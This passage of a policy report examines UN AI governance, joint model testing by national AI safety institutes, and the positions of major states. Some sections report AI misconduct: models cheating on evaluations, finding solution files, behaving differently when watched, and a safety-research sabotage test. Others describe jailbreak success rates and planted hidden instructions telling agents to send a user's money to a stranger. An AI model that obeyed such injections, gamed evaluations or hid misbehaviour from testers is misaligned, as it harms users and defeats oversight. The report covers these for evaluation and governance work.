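The complaint about frontier safety is harder to answer. Before the Dialogue, Finlay wrote in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026) that policymakers were regulating AI without agreed measurements, like trying to make roads safe without speed limits or crash tests. She wanted the Geneva meeting to connect the Panel with the Network's testing work. Guterres and Malhotra touched on frontier models, but the organisers gave the subject half of one of the four clusters. Meanwhile, G7 leaders discussed incident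 sharing at their own summit, where France also involved five partner countries, including India and Kenya, according to Brookings.

In her opening speech, López said that real participation takes capacity, meaning skills, infrastructure, money and institutions, as well as a seat at the meeting. A government with nobody who can read a model's test results can hardly judge whether the tests were adequate. This explains why governments ranked capacity first, and it is a strong reason to spend much of the Dialogue on it. It is a weaker reason to postpone frontier safety, because a country without its own testers is just as exposed to an AI agent that breaks into its hospitals' computer systems, and training those testers will take years.

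Komaitis (2026) made a broader criticism in *The Internet Had a North Star*. He found "polite consensus on the surface" but no shared idea of what governance is for. He argued that the Internet's builders at least agreed that networks should be able to connect, whatever their governments disagreed about. He also thought the United States and China were reluctant to commit themselves. The comparison is a little unfair to the Dialogue, since engineers had settled how networks connect long before most governments took an interest. But he is right that speakers in Geneva could endorse "governance" while wanting different things.

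Tammsaar said at the opening that the aim was to understand differences better, not to eliminate them, and López called Geneva "a point of departure". By that standard the meeting did reasonably well. In April, however, López had told reporters that the process aimed at tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. The most tangible product launched in the Tuesday plenary was an improved online catalogue of the UN's own AI projects. That is excusable for a first meeting, but would be less so for the second, which will have had a year of preparation.

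### Replies and rules

The Dialogue does not require governments to reply, as the lack of any response to Latvia's statement showed. Replies would also be hard to fit in, because the plenaries are too short for even one statement from each delegation.

UN agencies, unlike governments, have to report to the Dialogue. A 2025 General Assembly agreement on the information society required a working group of UN bodies to map their AI training and fellowships, look for gaps and report back. At the Tuesday plenary, UNESCO's representative announced 623 initiatives across 66 UN bodies and said that only 87 of the initiatives involved more than one body. The request for figures thus led the agencies to disclose publicly how little they work together. Governments could accept a similar request on a harmless subject, such as how many officials they have trained to evaluate AI.

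The Co-Chairs could also try a question hour. Governments would submit written questions a month ahead, and any government that received one could answer in the room, answer later in writing or decline. The resolution already lets the Co-Chairs choose the main topics, and they divided up the two days themselves in 2026. But a government that expects awkward questions could object to the format or stay away.

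The Dialogue also cannot adjust rules. The Co-Chairs can rearrange clusters and change the order of speakers, but nobody in Geneva could adopt Costa Rica's five proposals or set up the working group that WITNESS wanted. Governments' first chance to agree on a text of their own will be the common understandings in 2027.

Proposals also need someone to pursue them between meetings. López and Tammsaar's mandate ended with the summary of 8 September, and the president of the General Assembly did not appoint their successors, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, until 16 October. The Panel published its brief on the Hugging Face incident between those dates, when there was no Co-Chair to ask governments for their views on it.

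## How the safety institutes test models together

A UN body that wanted to check a developer's claims about a model would need engineers who can run the model and score its behaviour. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue tests models, but the Network's safety institutes employ such engineers. Since 2024, the institutes have practised testing the same models together.

### Members and a new name

The Network began in November 2024 with the same ten members it has now: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU has 27 member states, including France, so the Network covers 35 of the UN's 193 members. China, India and the countries of Latin America are not members.

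Almost at once, Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, asked whether cooperation would suffer from worries about the US institute's future and from Britain's apparent reluctance to make developers submit their models for testing. Both institutes survived, but in 2025 both governments removed "safety" from the institutes' names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST.

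The Network also changed its name that December, after a meeting in San Diego. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the members' "evolving priorities" and the speed of AI development, and announced that Britain would act as Network Coordinator. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the mission was to "make trust the foundation of progress". CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* interpreted the change as a move away from a narrower focus on safety frameworks.

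The Network's work changed less than its name. Its three published exercises all predate December 2025 and were already about how to measure models. The new name may still matter to outsiders, who could expect a network of safety institutes to tell them when a model is dangerous, because a network for measurement can more easily say that this is someone else's job.

### Three joint exercises

| | Pilot | Language exercise | Agent exercise |
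|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October–November 2024 | Published February 2025 | Published July 2025 |
| Leading institutes | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages), UK (cybersecurity) | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), UK (cybersecurity) |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (languages) | Unnamed |
| Tasks | Three public benchmarks | 699 prompts on five kinds of harm; hacking puzzles | 156 tasks for agents; 119 hacking puzzles |
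| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9 |

In the pilot, American, British and Singaporean engineers tested Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download, on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in many languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as members then called it, conceded that the mathematics and reading tests were probably too easy to separate leading models. The purpose was to learn how to run a test jointly. Each team wrote down its choices, such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers, and the experts met every week to compare them.

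The language exercise tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in languages such as Farsi and Kiswahili. Singapore's engineers ran the tests in all ten languages, and the other institutes translated prompts and graded answers in languages their staff speak. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports that graders accepted 85.1% of one model's answers on average and 73.7% of the other's. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English. The models did worst on jailbreaking prompts, which try to trick a model into ignoring its rules. In Japan's own run, these attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

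English was not always safer. On requests for private information, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, one by about 8 percentage points and the other by about 14. A company that tests its safeguards only in English could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well they work in other languages.

Vij and colleagues name the two models, one from the French company Mistral and one from Google, and show that one model's safeguards failed more often, but they do not reveal which. The members had agreed to concentrate on methods, and companies are probably more relaxed about tests that cannot embarrass them. But a reviewer would need to publish which model did worse. In the agent exercise, the members did not name the models at all.

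That exercise involved every member except the United States. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that gave agents simulated tools for jobs such as sending messages or money. Some tasks were openly criminal, and the agent passed by refusing. Others were innocent but led to a file with hidden instructions that the agent had to ignore, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. In the remaining tasks, an ordinary request contained a trap. For example, a user might ask the agent to post prepared tweets, one of which included a password.

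Depending on the language, the larger, closed model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks and the smaller, open one passed 14% to 35%. Even the highest of these rates was below the rate for the worst category in the language exercise. Seah and colleagues warn that the two exercises used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only weak evidence that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots.

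These pass rates measure competence as well as caution. In English, agents could not carry out around 30% of the harmless tasks. Canada's team found that agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, and concluded that this was because they were worse at following instructions in Farsi. The team expects them to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. A government that read only the headline score would conclude that agents are safer in Farsi.

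The EU's AI Office ran the cybersecurity tests with Britain and Australia, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). They gave two open models 40 professional-level hacking puzzles and 79 easier ones, ten times each, and then changed one setting at a time. The choice of puzzles affected the results far more than any setting did. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), hardly helped.

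The members learned from one exercise to the next. In the language exercise, Japanese graders could see an AI judge's verdict while making their own judgments. In a later exercise, Seah and colleagues kept the AI verdicts out of the graders' main worksheet and used two AI judges instead of one.

Joint testing has since slowed. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) ran a follow-up on agents that expose sensitive data during ordinary use, without any attacker. But in a November 2026 study, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found no further published exercise by the Network as a whole, a gap of sixteen months in which agents' capabilities changed quickly.

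### Why two testers get different scores

In the agent report, each team compared its own language with the same English run, but the chapters give different English pass rates for the larger model. Canada's chapter reports 57.1% and the French chapter 60%. The French team may have left out answers that nobody could grade, in which case both figures would be correct, since 89 passes are 57% of 156 tasks and 60% of 148.

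Chance causes larger differences. A language model chooses each next word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. The two models tried each of the 79 easier hacking puzzles ten times. One model solved 45 of the puzzles on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so on 39. Two institutes that each tried such a puzzle once could easily report opposite results. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the problem entirely, because answers can still vary with how a provider's servers group requests.

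Testers also have to decide how to score repeated attempts. If a model solves a puzzle on 30% of its attempts, a tester who averages ten attempts will report about 30%. A tester who records whether the model solved it at least once in ten attempts will report a success about 97% of the time, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%. The average is a better guide to what an ordinary user will see, but the "at least once" rule better reflects what a patient attacker can get by trying repeatedly.

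With 156 tasks and a pass rate near 46%, the margin of error is roughly eight percentage points. The overall pass rate was only three points lower in Hindi than in English, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Grading is the hardest part to standardise, because graders work under different laws and have different habits. Vij and colleagues describe a prompt about a rogue agent who disables copyright protection. The answers in French and English were similar, but the French grader thought the detail was enough to help someone disable the protection and the English grader did not. Canada's team found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because the poem's Canadian copyright expired in 2016. In South Korea, four reviewers disagreed with each other in several cases, and one sometimes changed their mind on a second reading.

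AI judges are faster than human graders but miss many unacceptable answers. Japanese graders found 81 of one model's 400 answers unacceptable, and the AI judge caught 41 of them. For the other model, it caught 11 of 30. The AI judge raised no false alarms, and the Japanese team thought it showed promise as a screening tool. That seems generous, since a screen's main purpose is to catch harmful answers, and this one missed about half or more. In the agent exercise, the AI judges' verdicts differed from people's on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

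Some differences come from mistakes. Seah and colleagues find in their statistical analysis that a higher temperature hurt one of the two hacking models and did not affect the other, but they swap the two models in their closing list of findings. Translation also caused errors when a team changed a name in a task but not in the tool the agent needed for it.

A company that disliked an institute's score could therefore object that the testers had used the wrong prompt, too few attempts or a degraded copy of the model, and sometimes it would be right. A review function needs testers and developers to agree on these choices before the test, and the Network's members have started to do this on paper.

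### The agreed practices

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of consensus and five open questions that the members published in February 2026. The members agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, choose settings that suit that purpose and check the results for faults. Evaluators should also report each test separately, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, and state how uncertain the results are. Headline findings should make sense to policymakers. The eighth point, that tests should cover different languages and cultures, is the only one that mentions safeguards, and the joint exercises probably influenced it.

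The open questions are closer to what a government would want to know. Members had not agreed whether every test should start from a theory of how a model could cause harm, what to test first when money is short, or how uniform reports should be. They had not settled how to test a whole product, including its tools and filters, instead of the model alone. They had not decided how much to publish, since a detailed account of a dangerous ability can help people reproduce it.

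The best practice document followed in July, when members met in Seoul. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a guide for outside evaluators who use existing tests and grade the answers by computer. One of its most useful rules concerns capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings to bring out a model's full abilities. Evaluators should make these adjustments using part of the questions, typically 70% to 80%, and keep the rest for the final score. Otherwise they may tune the model to the same questions they use to score it.

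The guide also tells evaluators to record the exact version of the model, the company that served it and every setting, and to compare AI judges with human graders on a sample of answers. It warns that models may cheat, for instance by finding solution files left in the test environment, or may behave differently when they notice they are being tested. OpenAI's agents cheated on an evaluation in the same month.

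But the guide leaves out most of the tests relevant to such an incident. It excludes dedicated guidance on agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and tests of propensity (what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do). Two institutes that follow the guide should get more similar scores, but it also excludes the interpretation of results, so it doesn't help them decide which scores should worry a government.

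The members are working on some of these gaps. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists three papers on the open questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except about material such as data on chemical or biological weapons. France's institute advised evaluators with little money to ask first which decision a test will inform. The members' next priority is guidance on agents, but they have not given a date for it.

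### What the institutes can see

The joint exercises relied mainly on open models, which an institute can download and run without asking the developer. The most capable models are usually closed, and most institutes depend on the developer's goodwill to study them in depth. In late 2024 the American and British institutes tested two closed models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the testers had access for "a limited period". MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks because the two institutes had run "separate but complementary tests" on Claude. The institutes published those results four weeks after Anthropic released Claude.

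Voluntary access also differs from one company to the next. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), British testers examined whether models would sabotage safety research in a simulated AI laboratory. They found no sabotage by three Anthropic models or by OpenAI's GPT-5. They could read the Anthropic models' full chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but not GPT-5's, so the GPT-5 result rests on less evidence. The testers add that a model might misbehave only when it was confident that nobody would catch it.

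No other member of the Network can legally require as much from developers across such a large market as the EU can. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, test models itself under conditions set out in the Act, and fine companies that refuse. These powers cover American and Chinese companies that offer such models in the EU. If the Network wanted more information about models, the Commission would be a good place to start.

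But EU officials cannot freely share what they learn with the other members. The Act obliges them to protect trade secrets, and a company's agreement to give British engineers early access to its model does not extend to eight other governments. The members could ask developers for a standard agreement that lets several institutes test together. This would take less of companies' staff time than separate requests, although some might prefer to deal with each government individually.

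### Could the Network work for a UN review?

Some international bodies already rely on national laboratories. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the worldwide ban on these weapons, sends samples to at least two laboratories in its member states. To qualify, a laboratory has to pass regular proficiency tests on samples whose contents the organisers know. A government that disputes a finding then has to explain why two competent laboratories agreed.

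The Network has some of what such a system needs. Its members share testing software and a written method, their engineers have worked together across borders and languages, and they have publicly acknowledged their own errors. Their work could lay the groundwork for a review before governments agree to one, as seismic experts did for the nuclear test-ban treaty.

The institutes have nothing like a proficiency test. Their joint exercises could not show which institute was right, because nobody knows the right answer for an ordinary model. Organisers could get round this by training a model to misbehave in a way that only they know, then asking each institute to find the fault. Governments might resist this because an institute that missed the fault would be embarrassed, but a UN review could hardly rely on institutes whose skill nobody had checked.

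The Network also has no treaty or secretariat. Britain's government helps by coordinating the members, but it could stop. Members may skip an exercise, as the United States did in July 2025, although the others still used an American version of the hacking puzzles. The members have not jointly reported on whether a developer kept a safety commitment. When the Panel needed an outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, it used METR's.

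Membership would cause more trouble at the UN. China is second only to the United States in producing notable models, and Beijing would have little reason to accept a verdict on a Chinese model from ten testers who include the Americans but no Chinese. The American account of the Network's purpose makes this worse. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will continue to argue for US interests there. The British government speaks only of trust and shared science, but a Chinese diplomat could object to the Network by quoting the American account alone.

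Poorer countries might have a different objection. Adan and colleagues found that the leading institutes ran the models in all three exercises. Kenya, the only African member, wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, including phishing and impersonation, but has no documented run of a model in any exercise. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the countries best placed to notice the errors had the least control over the tools. Canada has no documented run either, so income may not be the whole explanation, and the records do not show whether either country wanted a larger role.

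Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. This would slow the exercises, and some institutes would need money for computing power. But if Singapore and Britain ran the tests for a UN review while Kenya translated the questions, many members of the Group of 77 would see it as the kind of arrangement they already complain about.

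The Network therefore looks unlikely to get a formal role while its membership stays as it is. The Panel could still consult individual institutes as outside experts, and Panel member Qinghua Lu contributed to both the language and the agent exercises. The Panel could ask two institutes, and a Chinese laboratory if Beijing agreed, to repeat a developer's published test on a model already on the market. An open model would be easier to start with, since independent researchers who probe closed models risk losing their access, as Adan and colleagues point out.

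The easiest step requires no testing. Whenever the Panel cites a developer's claim about what a model can do, it could check whether the developer recorded the information requested in the July guide, such as the number of attempts and the grading method, and note anything missing.

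## What the United States, China and other states want

The Network includes the United States but not China. China supports the Panel and the Dialogue, but the United States has called them an overreach and voted against appointing the Panel's members. Most other governments want to work with both powers, so any proposal for regular review or consultation has to overcome that division.

### The United States

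The United States joined the consensus on resolution 79/325 in August 2025, but on 12 February 2026 it asked for a recorded vote on the 40 Panel members and voted no. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), 117 states voted in favour and only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 UN members did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*.

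The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to return to its core missions of peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and to stop trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Associated Press also quotes Lauren Lovelace of the US mission as saying that her country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and would instead work with "like-minded nations". *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the Trump administration thinks global governance would slow innovation and the spread of American values, and so hurt the United States in its race with China.

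These reasons make more sense as a prediction than as a description of the Panel, which cannot regulate anything. A government that expects a modest forum to grow into a regulator has good reason to object early, and American officials seem to expect this, as do the UN's most hopeful supporters.

The United States objected to the Panel "as currently constituted", which leaves some room for compromise. The UN could address the American complaint about how it chose the members by publishing its selection method, but it could not resolve the complaint about overreach without giving up its work on AI. The United States does not reject every UN body that examines conduct. At the same meeting, the General Assembly appointed an American, Paul Hanna, to the unit that inspects the UN's management, and nobody asked for a vote.

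The United States has been quiet in the two bodies since then. It did not speak when Bengio and Ressa briefed the General Assembly in June. In Geneva, where many countries sent ministers, it sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office. According to the United Nations transcript, she described how governments can speed up the use of AI and earn public trust in it. On security, she said companies know the state of the technology and governments do not, so voluntary cooperation between them is the only approach "agile enough". She did not mention the Panel or the Dialogue before the chair moved on in the middle of her sentence.

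Her statement still matters for a review function. According to Brookings, an executive order of June 2026 lets developers give the US government up to 30 days' access to certain advanced models before release, and rules out compulsory licensing. The National Security Agency is one of the bodies in charge, and what it learns about a model is unlikely to reach the 40 scientists on the UN panel.

### China

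China takes nearly the opposite position at the UN. According to CSIS, China has consistently supported international bodies, including at the Bletchley summit, in the General Assembly's work on capacity-building, and at the 2025 Paris summit, whose declaration it signed. In June 2026, its delegate told the General Assembly that China wanted the UN to lead on AI governance and that the world did not want an "AI Iron curtain", according to UN Transcripts. The phrase was probably a criticism of American limits on the export of advanced chips.

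China has asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue, encourage developers to release their technology openly, consider countries at every stage of development, and be scientifically neutral. Its request for "practical, effective, and actionable" recommendations is harder to reconcile with resolution 79/325, which calls for non-prescriptive reports. If the Panel began to recommend policies, as China would like, the United States would have a stronger argument that the UN was trying to regulate AI.

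China said little about safety in either of those statements, but its law and research go further. Unnamed participants at a Brookings meeting in July said that Chinese AI law now includes the categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk from the international safety reports. They disagreed on whether Chinese officials would take catastrophic risk seriously before seeing evidence of human-level AI. At the ITU's summit in Geneva that month, a Chinese government research academy invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating models. The academy might help bring a Chinese laboratory into joint tests.

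China is also building an organisation of its own. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders later that year. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to set it up, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. Such agreements usually take effect only after enough governments ratify them.

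Chinese officials present the organisation as a place to cooperate on innovation, so it is not obviously a forum for complaints. Participants at the Brookings meeting noted that it had no Western signatories and few African ones, and that few signatories sent high-level representatives. They thought it was more about appearances than commitments. But 29 signatories is a respectable start one year after the body was proposed. If it distributes Chinese money and computing power, poorer governments may give it more attention than a UN meeting that offers neither.

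The United States also leads a club, Pax Silica, which has 24 signatories and aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. El Salvador, which co-chaired the Dialogue, and Costa Rica, which helped negotiate resolution 79/325, joined it in June 2026, as did the EU. They evidently saw no need to choose between Pax Silica and the UN.

### Developing countries

The Group of 77 and China issues common statements on behalf of governments with very different interests. They agree most on money, skills and computing power. In Geneva, Uganda's minister said that Africa has less than 1% of the world's computing power for AI, according to the United Nations. Pakistan and Zimbabwe supported a global fund for AI, which Guterres has proposed. Senegal spoke for a new network of training centres whose hosts include China, Germany, India and Japan. The network is one of the few AI projects that rival powers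 share.

Indonesia's minister summed up her country's position as "capacity before compliance". Malawi's minister explained why, saying his country lacks reliable power, affordable data and enough trained people. Others still expect it to meet the same standards as rich countries, he said, so it must either accept unacceptable risks or fall behind. These governments are unlikely to welcome a review of how well they follow rules they lack the means to apply.

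Developing countries may be more willing to see others reviewed than to be reviewed themselves. Uganda told the General Assembly in June that developing countries lack the basic scientific equipment to evaluate advanced AI systems, and asked the Panel for independent assessments they could use. Bangladesh asked how countries that mostly use AI could keep large technology companies from exploiting their dependence. The South Centre (2026), a research and policy organisation run by developing countries, told the Dialogue that governments needed to carry out their existing commitments, with financing and "measurable progress". A yearly table of what each donor had promised and delivered in AI training would be one such review. Rich governments already report their aid spending to the OECD, so they would struggle to argue that the table is unworkable.

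Developing countries also want governments to stay in charge. The Arab Group told the General Assembly that AI governance should rest on consensus among states and on each state's right to make its own policy. Egypt asked how the Panel would inform negotiations while "preserving the central role of Member States". India insisted in June that the Panel keep strictly to its mandate, but in Geneva its minister called the Dialogue "a deciding forum", although the resolution gives it no power to make decisions.

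Other states want more rules. Bahrain is leading early work on a study for a global treaty on AI, and Mali asked for clear international rules that protect developing countries' rights over their data. Russia, which is not in the Group of 77, supports the complaint that a few countries hold most of the technology, but wants the Panel to cover only non-military AI. Russia also asked the Co-Chairs about self-improving AI and how humans could keep control.

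### The European Union

The EU's main concern is the Panel's independence. According to the *EU Statement* (2026), the EU's delegate asked the Co-Chairs in June how the Panel would, without exceeding its mandate, tell governments that a finding called for action. She also asked whether the report would treat industrial AI and robots as seriously as language models. Europe is stronger in industry than in chatbots, so scientific balance would also serve its economic interests.

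In Geneva, the EU wanted to stop a race to the bottom in which countries pursue technology "at any cost". The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) says that governments are basing decisions on projections, advocacy and competitive pressure, and that the Panel must work free of outside influence. The UN transcript shows that Roberto Viola, the European Commission official who gave the speech, left out both passages, probably to save time.

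Britain wants outsiders to be able to check that the Panel is independent. In February it urged the Panel's new members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. In June it was still asking whether the Panel would publish its methodology.

The EU's other priority is the participation of companies, researchers and civil society groups, which it calls an "essential precondition" for the Dialogue's results to be relevant. This puts it at odds with governments that want states to decide. Participation would help a review, because outsiders often hold the evidence and have fewer reasons to hold back criticism. It could hinder consultation, because a government is less likely to admit that an AI system on its territory has gone wrong when several hundred organisations are listening. The Dialogue could keep its open sessions and also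 let states meet in private.

### A direct line between Washington and Beijing

Some consultation on AI may already be moving outside the UN. After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Americans call the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement a day later called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November.

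American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first government talks on AI, which produced no joint statement. At a meeting that November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Resolution 79/325 excludes that subject from the Dialogue.

A direct line between Washington and Beijing suits the most dangerous incidents better than a yearly conference. If an AI agent from an American laboratory got into a Chinese power grid, officials in Beijing would want to know within hours whether it was an attack, and Washington would probably not explain itself in front of 192 other states. But either government can refuse to use the line. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

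The arrangement also does nothing for third countries. The Latvian delegate who spoke in Geneva about a disinformation network could not use it, nor could a health ministry in Kenya after an attack by an American or Chinese agent. The UN could offer these countries a simple version, a list of officials in each government who will take a call about an AI incident.

States already have such a list for cyberattacks, and the United States takes part in the wider process. In the 2025 session of the General Assembly it joined the consensus on a resolution about digital security. The United States' *Explanation of vote* recognises the "significance of the Global Mechanism", a permanent UN forum on digital security, as long as it does not add exorbitant costs. The forum deals with how states behave online, which could include an attack by AI agents on another country's computers. A government that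 wants answers about such an attack might do better to raise it there than at the Dialogue, because Washington has not objected to the forum's existence.

### The Security Council

The Security Council has 15 members, including the United States and China, and its mandate is peace and security. The non-military limit in resolution 79/325 does not apply to it. When Altman and Bengio addressed the Council on 23 September 2026, its members were free to ask about autonomous weapons or AI in military command systems. The United States can hardly call such questions an overreach, because in February it named peace and security first among the UN's core missions.

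The Security Council's powers go well beyond the Dialogue's. It can investigate a situation that might endanger peace, any UN member can bring one to its attention, and some of its decisions bind every state. In 2004 it used its power to bind states to require all countries to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and to report what they had done to a committee, which examined the reports. It did this without a treaty, so it could in principle create a review function for AI faster than the General Assembly could.

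China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States can each veto substantive decisions in the Security Council, and Chinese and American companies build most of the leading AI models. The five countries cannot veto a decision to hold another meeting, because it is procedural. Regular briefings are therefore realistic, but a duty to report on AI incidents is not, unless the United States and China both want one.

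The Council first discussed AI in July 2023 and has returned to it since, but without a regular schedule. After the September briefing, attention at the UN moved to the Barbados summit in November. For now, governments can hear about dangerous AI at the Council, but they will probably use private channels for the questions they most need to ask each other.

### Can a review matter without the United States?

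A common argument holds that a body cannot review anything important if the leading AI power rejects it. The Panel's own figures on computing power and notable models support this argument, and American developers hold most of the unpublished test results a reviewer would need. Participants at the Brookings meeting doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, and agreed that American engagement would improve any forum's chances of success.

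The record of other UN reviews is discouraging as well. In November 2025 the United States did not attend the Universal Periodic Review of its human rights record, and other governments had no way to make it take part.

The best reply is that reviews of other countries continued. A review of how governments use AI in policing, welfare or schools would cover about 190 countries without American help, and it would matter to the people living in them. The same is true of a review of promises to pay for training and computing power. Only a review of the most advanced models depends heavily on the United States.

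Washington's refusal does not cut off all American information or participation. The EU can demand documents from American companies without the US government's agreement. The Panel wrote its brief on the Hugging Face incident from published material, without any known help from Washington. Two Americans, the computer scientist Vipin Kumar and the linguist Martha Palmer, sit on the Panel despite their government's vote. American companies also spoke in Geneva and at the Security Council.

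These routes are limited because the EU has to protect trade secrets and OpenAI could have published less. A UN body could compare American companies' public statements with their actions, but it could not find out much that they wanted to hide. So the argument holds for inspection but not for review in general.

The next American president takes office on 20 January 2029, three weeks before the terms of all 40 Panel members end. A new president would find the Panel easier to support if it has done careful work and avoided recommendations, but would have to start again if it no longer exists.

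### Cooperation as cover for racing

Critics also suspect that states attend these meetings to look responsible while they build AI as fast as they can. Much in the Geneva speeches fits this suspicion. Viola told the Dialogue that fast-moving AI carries "considerable societal risks", and in the same speech he promoted an "AI-first approach" and new European computing centres. Many ministers praised cooperation and then described a national AI strategy. China, too, calls for sharing at the UN while its companies compete for the lead. Attending places almost no burden on a government, since nobody at the Dialogue is asked to slow down or disclose anything.

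Research on human rights treaties shows the worry is reasonable. Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, found that governments often ratified such treaties as window dressing, and that some went on to behave worse. Because the treaties lacked enforcement, governments could take credit for ratifying them without changing their behavior. The Dialogue requires even less of governments than those treaties did.

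One weakness in this argument is that the United States, the country in the lead, has not sought cover for racing. It voted against the Panel, sent a junior delegation to Geneva and says openly that it intends to win. It would presumably be racing in the same way if the Dialogue did not exist. Wanting AI factories also does not make the EU insincere about safety, since a country can build more computing centres and still test what it runs in them.

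It is also hard to show that attending the Dialogue makes any government race faster on AI. For that to happen, a government would have to escape pressure at home or abroad by pointing to its good conduct at the UN, and there is little sign that voters or rivals follow the Dialogue that closely. The danger would grow if the meetings became better known without attendees taking on more obligations.

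But Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also found that human rights practice improved in countries with stronger links to international civil society, whose members could hold governments to the language they had accepted. Something similar happened after the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975. Soviet leaders mainly wanted recognition of Europe's borders, but dissidents set up a group to record violations of the human rights clauses, and Western diplomats raised their cases at follow-up meetings.

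That worked because there was a text to quote. The Helsinki clauses were fairly general, but they mentioned identifiable things, such as reuniting families across borders. A Geneva speech in favour of "trustworthy AI" gives a critic much less to use. The EU wants non-governmental groups to attend the Dialogue, and the South Centre wants measurable progress. Either demand would make it harder for governments to use the Dialogue as cover, and the two together would make it harder still. If a government had promised to publish its serious AI incidents each year, for example, the same groups would be at the next meeting and would know whether it had done so.

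## How four earlier bodies did or did not gain powers

The Soviet dissidents could quote the Helsinki clauses, but no standing body had to consider their complaints. The United States and the Soviet Union already had such a body for nuclear weapons, the Standing Consultative Commission, which began work in 1973 with agreed limits on weapons and a duty to discuss doubts about compliance. Three other bodies started with much less: a group of seismologists attached to the disarmament talks in Geneva from 1976, the Internet Governance Forum, which first met in 2006, and a series of temporary UN groups on how states behave in cyberspace.

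### A commission with limits to discuss

The idea of a permanent joint body came up in the first round of US-Soviet arms talks in 1969. According to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), both sides expected problems with any agreement and thought that such a body would make it more durable. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, which they signed in May 1972, limited each country to two sites, later one, for weapons that shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, with no more than 100 launchers at each site. A companion agreement stopped both from building new land-based launchers for long-range missiles.

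The treaty obliged the two governments to consider questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". The second phrase let an official ask about a puzzling building without accusing anyone of cheating. Each side would provide information "on a voluntary basis", so neither had to disclose anything.

The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Standing Consultative Commission* (1972) required at least two sessions a year and an extra one whenever either side asked. Under the Commission's 1973 regulations, either side could raise any matter within the Commission's remit at a meeting, even without notice, and could send messages between sessions. The proceedings stayed private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them.

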